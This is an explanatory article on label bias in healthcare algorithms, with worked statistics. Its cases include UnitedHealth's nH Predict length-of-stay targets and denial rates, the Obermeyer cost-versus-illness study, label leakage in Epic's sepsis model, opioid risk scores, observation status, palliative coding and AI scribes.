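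A target for the average stay works differently. The five patients would meet it exactly if everyone stayed as long as necessary. But suppose naviHealth judged each coordinator on 40 patients a quarter. With the same standard deviation and a correct forecast of 16 days, chance alone would give the coordinator's average a standard error of

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 1.3 \text{ days},$$

while the 1% margin is only 0.16 days. A coordinator who never shortened a stay would land within the margin in about one quarter out of ten. With the earlier 3% margin it would be about three out of ten. Over 40,000 patients, the standard error would shrink to 0.04 days, and the company as a whole would almost always meet the target without anyone interfering.

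A 1% target could therefore be very harmful as a standard for individual employees, even if it is harmless as a check on the whole company's forecasts. This makes the reports of discipline more worrying than the percentage itself. A coordinator whose patients happen to need longer stays can lower the average only by getting some of them discharged sooner, and the easiest to move may be those who were never far over their forecasts.

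As with Hartford's green alerts, staff who follow the forecast make it look more accurate, whether or not patients have recovered. Retraining the model on the shortened stays would make the problem worse. For the five patients, the new forecast would be 13.2 days. Using that as a limit would shorten the average stay to 11.7 days, which would become the next forecast, although the patients' needs had not changed.

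### What the denial rates show

UnitedHealth denied more care after naviHealth arrived. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that the company's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Riebel and colleagues use these figures in their motion. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed. UnitedHealth had brought in a contractor with its own reviewers and procedures, and the Senate investigators also discussed other software. Post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool. The pandemic also disrupted care during those years.

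The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published more recent figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers studied cover about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). Together they denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those they reconsidered.

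It would be a mistake to conclude that 95% of all denials were wrong. Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appealed, $r$ the share of appeals that succeeded, and $u$ the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of all denials that were wrong is

$$w = ar + (1-a)u = 0.171 + 0.82\,u.$$

Patients appealed 18 of 100 denials, and the insurers overturned about 17 of those. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the 82 that weren't appealed were all right, to 99%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower than the 95% overturned on appeal. But patients who have just left hospital may be too ill or tired to appeal, even with a strong case.

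Even the 17% depends on treating a successful appeal as proof of a mistake. The original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available if the facility sent new records on appeal. Insurers also decided these appeals themselves, so they may have wrongly upheld some denials. The inspector general concluded, more narrowly, that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care.

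The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict is much weaker evidence. Potter traces it to the lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If the 0.2% refers to denials, patients appealed 20 out of every 10,000 and won 18. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. A wrong denial also wouldn't necessarily be the algorithm's error, because the physician may have made the mistake without it.

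The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth, counted as an insurer, reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. The difference in denial rates could partly reflect which patients each reviewer assessed. Across all reviewers, 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes were denied, compared with 11% from everyone else.

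These data cover requests for admission, but most of the plaintiffs lost coverage during a stay, so the data don't test the use of nH Predict that matters most in the lawsuit. They also come from June 2024, more than a year after UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests. If that is true, naviHealth's high denial and reversal rates arose without nH Predict, and removing an algorithm isn't enough to fix poor decisions. To test the tool's effect, a study would need to follow patients already in a facility and compare their forecasts with when their coverage ended and how well they had recovered by then.

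### What the court has decided

The federal court in Minnesota has not ruled on whether nH Predict led to anyone being denied care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that a particular patient needed more rehabilitation. If physicians made the final decisions as promised, the claims could fail even if the forecasts led coordinators to refer patients too early.

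In March 2026 the plaintiffs won access to much of the evidence they wanted. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins also ordered the company to produce documents dating back to November 2017 about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code and underlying data. She cited denial rates reported by the Senate to explain why older records are relevant, but did not decide whether the tool determined coverage, leaving that question for later in the case.

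The coordinators' records could show whether managers applied the 1% target to individuals and what happened to those who missed it. UnitedHealth's latest audit of its own medical policies doesn't help answer either question. Parduhn (2026) reported in November, in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, that the audit found minor problems in how the company develops the policies but did not examine how staff apply them.

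The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask for that and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Elkins told both sides at a hearing on 1 September to propose new deadlines, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

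At the same hearing she let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they were paying for human review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. On that theory, the court could award damages without working out how many days of rehabilitation anyone lost.

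## What goes wrong when a model is trained on the wrong label?

A model trained to predict length of stay from past rehabilitation records reflects when insurers stopped paying as well as how much care patients needed. Length of stay therefore has weak construct validity as a measure of need. Label bias occurs when a label's error is larger for some patients than for others, rather than about the same for everyone. As a result, care can go to the wrong people.

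### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra help to the patients who need the most care, but its records show only the care that patients received. Let $N$ be a patient's need and $Y$ the training label, measured in the same units:

$$Y = N - a_g$$

Here $a_g$ is the access gap for group $g$, meaning the care that its members need but don't get. Let the model be perfect, so that its score $R$ always equals $Y$. Among patients in group $g$ with a score of $r$, the average need is

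$$E[N \mid R=r,\; g] = r + a_g.$$

At the same score, patients in the group with the larger gap between need and label are sicker. A patient who needs 8 units of care and has a gap of 3 scores 5. Another who needs 6 units and has no gap scores 6, so the hospital helps the healthier patient first. A more powerful model wouldn't change this, because the score already matches the label exactly. If both groups had the same gap, every score would be too low by the same amount and the ranking would be correct.

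The gap between label and need matters most when a programme has few places. Suppose need follows the same normal distribution in two groups, but the label understates it by half a standard deviation in the second. A cut-off that selects half of the first group selects 31% of the second, while one that selects 3% of the first selects only 0.9% of the second.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, American hospitals and insurers use software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured,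 at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score was well calibrated across groups as a forecast of cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same average cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

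Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements strengthen the evidence because a count of conditions depends partly on what doctors record, while a blood test is harder to distort.

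The access gap explains how both findings can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race, but that could not solve the problem because past costs already reflect the gap.

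To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity but doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used recorded illness, which a model has to forecast, and brought in no sick white patients from below the cutoff.

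Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, while a random choice among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

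| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences in accuracy were small compared with the near doubling of the share of Black patients. A developer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice of label didn't matter.

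The researchers took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the model's inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records. The paper describes plans to use a better label in a future version, but it doesn't show that any patient received more care.

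The new labels may also reflect unequal access to care. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions can miss some of the sickest patients. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that proxy outcomes can measure access to care instead of illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to examine how far diagnosis codes lag behind disease.

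*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method for catching the problem earlier, and tests it on the same three labels. AEquity could identify the least biased label using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But it can only compare labels that someone has already thought of and collected.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of construct validity, because it reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the tester checks cost as a measure of use, but a tester who checked it as a measure of need, and compared the scores with blood tests as Obermeyer and colleagues did, would have rejected it.

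*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes profiles of the biases in a dataset, with the European Union's AI Act in mind. It cautions that existing methods for correcting biased labels depend on simplifying assumptions. In the algebra above, for example, a developer could add $a_g$ back to each score, but only after learning the size of $a_g$ from another measure of need.

### When cost is the right target

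A hospital or insurer may reply that it predicted cost because it wanted to control costs, and cost is the right thing to predict for some purposes. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know how much it will pay, which doesn't include care that members need but never get. The cost model was accurate and well calibrated across races for that purpose, and a model of illness would have given the wrong total.

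Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label for a care-management programme that aimed partly to save money. But such a programme can save money only by preventing costs, and a patient with a planned organ transplant will be expensive however often a nurse phones her. The evidence the researchers cite suggests that these programmes work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The table shows that the model trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs than the model trained on total costs. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had reason to change the label, and the change would have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

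Avoidable cost is still only an approximation of how much the programme would reduce a patient's costs, which is what the hospital wants to know. No patient's record contains the cost both with and without the programme.

### How decisions shape the records

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use causal diagrams to trace how a label comes to differ from what a decision-maker wants to know. They separate the unobserved target, such as medical need, from the recorded proxy and from the decisions that may affect both.

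- **Measurement error** occurs when the proxy differs systematically from the target, as when a hospital records cost in place of illness.
- **Treatment effects** occur when past care changed the outcome, as when pneumonia patients survive because doctors rushed them to intensive care, and a model then learns that patients like them are at low risk.
- **Selective observation** occurs when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome, as when a heart problem appears in the records only if a doctor ordered the blood test for it.

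Guerdan and colleagues list two further sources, selection bias and confounding, which make the others harder to correct. Doctors don't choose whom to treat or test at random, and they may rely on signs that are never recorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

Developers choose a variable to stand in for the target, then train the model to predict that variable. Testing the model on new records measures how well it predicts the variable, but can't show whether the variable was a good choice, because the new records contain the same proxy and not the target.

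Even a careful test of a model can fail when patients' outcomes are missing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) took a model trained at one hospital's intensive care units and estimated its error at three others, where outcomes were known only for patients whose clinicians had ordered a particular laboratory test. Nobody could check the estimates, because the other patients had no test results. In simulations, where the true outcomes were known, methods that corrected only for the missing tests or only for differences between hospitals could give inaccurate estimates of how well the model worked. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies uncertain labels in predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, no one can learn whether the patient would have recovered.

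### A sepsis alert that follows the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids can save a patient's life, but the early signs are vague, so hospitals want software that alerts doctors to sepsis before they notice it themselves. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a widely used sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

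Epic identified patients with sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. It set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, so the label left out sepsis that clinicians missed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

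The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model's score rises at 9:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:00. In a standard test, this counts as 45 minutes' warning from the model, although the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has reached the model through its inputs.

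In 2021 Singh's team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. They used a definition of sepsis closer to Medicare's and left out scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The area under the curve (0.5 is no better than guessing) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* reports that the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that was not clinically meaningful.

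In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
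|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of clinical recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model has less information earlier in a stay, which makes the task harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its result also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.06 more, which its use of clinicians' orders might explain. Whatever the cause, Epic's model was no better than guessing during the hours when a warning would have been most useful.

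A weak predictor can still speed up treatment if it prompts staff to act on what they already suspect. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that when staff could see alerts from Epic's software, flagged emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than flagged patients who received usual care. But a retrospective study of 226 emergency patients, described in Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), found no effect on time to antibiotics.

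### How the revised model performs

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, Sepsis-3. Hospitals retrain the new model on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

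*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the new one was clearly better. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, the new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90.

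False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The test also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

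These patients and scores came from hospitals where staff could see the alerts, which may have influenced the label. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. Like Hartford's green alerts, a sepsis alert can therefore make its own prediction look correct, in this case by prompting those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, which makes a large effect on the label unlikely. But the hospitals had all used the old model before, so their earlier rates may already have included some cases recorded because of its alerts.

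In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently tested a new model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which identified 5,832 cases; 0.85 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, which identified 3,881; and 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, which identified 2,366. The model and patients were the same each time, so the differences came from the definitions. A hospital comparing two sepsis products therefore needs to check that their makers used the same one.

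The new model may still depend partly on signs that a doctor is already worried. For Sepsis-3, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores after the first lactate order, though excluding those after the first antibiotic or blood culture order made no difference. They nevertheless conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

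Even a silent test can't correct the label. If a patient has sepsis but nobody orders cultures and antibiotics, the patient is labeled as not having sepsis under Sepsis-3, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. The same can happen when early treatment prevents organ failure. The model could therefore be more accurate than these studies suggest for the patients an alert should help most. To find out, physicians would have to review a sample of records without relying on those orders.

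The label can also distort studies of whether the alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once staff began receiving alerts from Epic's model. That study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would have fallen even if no additional patient had survived.

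### Why developers carry on with a bad label

Developers often know that their label is wrong. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 about decision-support models that use the free text in health records. The search found 72 records, or 54 without duplicates, and 10 of those were papers that described developing such a model.

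For each paper, they identified the main clinical goal and worked out what the model would have to predict to meet it, and who or what should supply the labels. They then compared this ideal target variable with the one the developers had used. Three of the ten had a clear mismatch:

| Clinical goal | What the label recorded |
|---|---|
| Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's priority criteria | Past decisions, which did not always follow the criteria |
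| Find cancer patients whose depression doctors miss | Depression that doctors had diagnosed |
| Choose the best treatment for low back pain | The treatment to which patients were referred, with no record of whether it worked |

In all three cases, the available data determined the label. The developers acknowledged the problem and described how to create a better dataset, but this would have taken too much time or money. They instead pursued other goals that the existing data could support. For example, a model that copies past referral decisions can still save staff time, and researchers can still use a model that predicts the usual back-pain treatment to test whether adding text from referral letters improves accuracy.

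Those can be worthwhile aims, and publishing a failed attempt helps other researchers. But Kernahan and colleagues point out that none of the three papers considered whether automation was desirable if it didn't improve the decisions. A hospital that automated the old referral decisions would make the same mistakes faster. Kernahan and colleagues recommend that developers define the data they need before choosing a dataset, and decide in advance what would make them stop.

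Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is. They also lacked full access to the underlying data, so some of the other seven labels may have faults that the papers don't reveal. The three papers discussed their labels' limits in the main text but did not make those limits clear in their abstracts. The back-pain abstract described a model for "suggesting optimal treatments", although it had learned only which treatments patients were sent to.

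## How do risk scores and billing codes mislabel patients?

A patient label is any score, code or category attached to a patient that affects how others treat that patient. Predictive models produce some labels, while doctors and billing staff assign others to follow payment rules. When a hospital adds a score or code to a patient's record, the next doctor, pharmacist or insurer may act on it without knowing where it came from.

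| Patient label | Who assigns it | Number it serves | What can happen to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High opioid risk score | Software that reads prescription or health records | Overdoses | A doctor or pharmacist refuses pain relief |
| Observation status | Doctors and the hospital's billing reviewers | Payments, readmissions | Higher bills, no cover for nursing care |
| Palliative-care code | Doctors and hospital coders | Adjusted death rate | Poor care becomes harder to notice |
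| More severe diagnosis | Doctors, often prompted by software | Payment per visit or stay | Higher bills and a sicker record |
| Poor prognosis | A predictive model | Use of scarce or burdensome treatment | Loss of a treatment that might have worked |

### Opioid risk scores

American states track prescriptions for controlled drugs in databases called prescription drug monitoring programs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, turns these records into risk scores for doctors and pharmacists. It has reached 52 of the 54 US programs, according to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*. The overdose score runs from 0 to 999. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* lists its inputs as doses of opioids, sedatives and stimulants, overlaps between prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies.

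Bamboo Health trained its model on more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 who had been prescribed controlled drugs but had not died this way. People who see many prescribers may well be at higher risk on average, but the number of prescribers doesn't show why they see so many. A cancer patient may get opioids from a surgeon, an oncologist and a family doctor, then fill the prescriptions at the hospital and near home. Someone hiding each prescription from the other doctors could have the same number of prescribers and pharmacies. In one study, a fifth of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had cancer.

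Cochran and colleagues compared NarxCare scores with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use, in a convenience sample from Ohio and Indiana. The false-positive rate was 17% and the false-negative rate was 13%. Agreement beyond chance was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But patients may not admit to using drugs, so some scores counted as false positives could be correct. The questionnaire also doesn't measure overdoses.

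Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, tried to rebuild the NarxCare model from Bamboo Health's published description, using California's prescription database and a set of insurance claims. Their versions had a precision (the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome) between 0.01 and 0.32, while the company reported 0.75. The rebuilt models predicted addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses instead of overdose deaths, so this wasn't a test of NarxCare itself. Only about 1% of the California patients started addiction treatment, and with an outcome that rare, even a useful model raises mostly false alarms. Neither Wang and colleagues nor a doctor looking at the score can tell whether undisclosed inputs or a flaw in the original testing explains the gap.

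Epic's opioid score, which uses the whole health record, has had a more direct test. In 2026 Hooker, Rossom and colleagues reported on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems, none of whom had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. The score flagged 2,665 of them as high risk. Within a year, 185 of the flagged patients (7%) had overdosed or received the diagnosis, as had 2,177 patients who were not flagged. The score therefore missed 92% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, even though flagged patients were about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have one and the area under the curve was a respectable 0.815. Hooker told Filter, in *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, that the missed patients were the greater worry, since the tool was meant to direct help to them. Some of the patients counted as false alarms may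 also have had an addiction that no doctor had diagnosed.

### Errors that fall on some patients more than others

These error rates are averages, so they don't show which patients are mislabeled most often. Suppose none of 1,000 patients is at risk of an overdose, and 100 of them have cancer. If the software flags 50% of the patients with cancer and 5% of the other 900, it produces 95 false labels. The average error rate is 9.5%, but the cancer patients, a tenth of the total, receive more than half of the false labels. A higher threshold would reduce the number of false labels, but the cancer patients could still receive most of them. Fixing that would require data showing that cancer explains the prescriptions, and a prescription database doesn't contain diagnoses.

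Cochran and colleagues found that falsely high scores were most common among people with severe pain and those who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, argues that the scores are probably also inflated for women and racial minorities with complex pain, and for poor, uninsured and rural patients. That argument is based on what the score counts, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of error rates between groups.

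There is less evidence about what happens to patients after a false label. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has said prescription-monitoring data led practices to dismiss patients. Bamboo Health says its tools should never replace a doctor's decision. A *Wired* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes Kathryn, a patient whose medical practice dismissed her after a high score. The only other physician she saw was a psychiatrist, and she took a sedative for post-traumatic stress disorder. Combining sedatives with opioids raises the risk of overdose, so her score may have reflected a real danger, but dismissing her did not reduce it.

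Oliva and Pendo (2025) argue that refusing care because of such scores can amount to disability discrimination. Their argument is legal and doesn't establish how often refusals happen. Picco, Xia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 598 Australian pharmacists about refusing prescriptions after alerts from monitoring programs, in *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?* Pharmacists in Western Australia were significantly less likely to refuse, so whether an alert leads to a refusal may depend partly on where the patient lives.

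A false label can also cause the harm it predicts. Studies link forced cuts in opioid doses to a higher risk of overdose. If a doctor stops a low-risk patient's prescription because her risk score is wrongly high, and she then overdoses on illegal drugs, the score will appear to have been right.

### Two midnights

Observation began as a way to give doctors time to decide whether to admit a patient. In 2013 Medicare introduced the two-midnight rule. Under this rule, a hospital can admit a patient only if the doctor reasonably expects her to need hospital care across at least two midnights. Otherwise she is under observation and counts as an outpatient, though she is often on the same ward with the same nurses as admitted patients. Haselden and Rahman (2023), in *Cheating the Rules of Admission With "Observation"*, explain how the rule separates the label from the patient's condition.

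Suppose one patient arrives at 11 p.m. on Monday and needs 26 hours of care. Her stay crosses two midnights, so she qualifies as an inpatient. Another arrives two hours later and needs 46 hours, but he is an outpatient because his stay ends at 11 p.m. on Wednesday and crosses only one midnight. The rule can even put patients in intensive care under observation if doctors expect them to recover quickly, although Haselden and Rahman describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

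Hospitals have reasons to choose observation when they are unsure whether to admit a patient. Medicare's auditors may refuse to pay anything for a short stay billed as an admission, and observation stays don't count as readmissions. Doctors also find it hard to predict how long a patient will need to stay. In a study that Haselden and Rahman cite, 19% of observation patients were later admitted and 22% stayed for more than 48 hours.

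In 2023 a Medicare inpatient paid a single deductible of $1,600, while an observation patient generally paid 20% of the charge for each service. At those rates, observation costs the patient more once the charges exceed $8,000. Most patients pay less under observation, but about 10% paid more in 2009. Patients can lose more after they leave the hospital, because Medicare covers a skilled nursing facility only after three days as an inpatient. A patient who spends those three days under observation may have to pay for rehabilitation or go without it.

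Hospitals place Black and Hispanic patients under observation more often than white patients, and low-income patients more often than those with higher incomes. To find out whether hospitals also mislabel these groups more often, researchers would have to compare patients who needed the same amount of care. Some studies suggest that patients of colour do better under observation than when admitted. But even if hospitals mislabelled every group at the same rate, the errors would harm poor patients more, because the same bill is harder for them to pay.

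Haselden and Rahman suggest that hospitals could assign the status after the stay, based on how long the patient was there. Hospitals would no longer have to guess the length of stay, but they could still gain by keeping a patient past the second midnight.

### Palliative codes and the death rate

A palliative-care code records that a patient is receiving care meant to relieve symptoms rather than to cure, but it can also make a hospital's death rate look better. England's standardised mortality ratio is 100 when a hospital has as many deaths as expected. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* explains that statistical models calculate the expected deaths from routine administrative records, so a change in coding can alter the ratio even if the same patients die.

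In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients die, exactly as many as expected. The model had given 20 of them a 10% risk of dying. If the hospital adds a palliative code to those 20 records and the model then puts their risk at 60%, expected deaths rise by 10. The ratio of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, falls from 100 to 91. If the ratio instead excludes palliative patients, 80 deaths remain against 98 expected, and it falls to 82.

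Some adjustment for end-of-life care is fair, because a hospital that admits people for it shouldn't look dangerous when they die. The label is misleading when staff add it to a patient who came in for treatment and began dying because the treatment went wrong. It may make no difference to that patient's care, but it puts later patients at risk, because without it a high death rate might have prompted someone to investigate.

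England's ratio fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, according to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* Palliative coding can't easily explain the whole fall, because a simpler ratio for emergency admissions, adjusted only for age, sex and diagnosis, also fell by 21% between 2004/5 and 2008/9. The two ratios cover different patients and years, though, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much coding contributed. Plotting actual and expected deaths separately, as *A Simple Insightful Approach* recommends, would at least show which had changed.

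### Sicker on paper

Doctors are paid more for complex visits and hospitals for sicker patients, so a more detailed note can increase the payment. AI scribes listen to an appointment and draft the note, and other software suggests billing codes. The share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*.

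Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* examined claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, HLTH (2026) reports. But coding became more intensive in every type of outpatient care. In emergency departments nationwide, for example, the share of visits in one of the higher billing categories rose from 32.5% to 39.6% between 2018 and 2023. Since all six systems adopted scribes, comparing them with one another can't separate the software's effect from the national trend.

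A study at the University of California, San Francisco, compared doctors who used AI scribes with doctors who didn't. Those who used scribes saw 2.8% more patients, and insurers denied the same proportion of their claims, according to UCSF. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* puts the extra revenue at $3,044 per physician a year, far below the roughly $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises, according to HLTH. The doctors who used scribes had volunteered to do so early, so they may have differed from their colleagues. The study's lead author, A Jay Holmgren, said it was still unclear whether the gains came from more services or from changes in coding. The similar denial rates are evidence that insurers accepted the notes, but insurers could have accepted exaggerated notes too.

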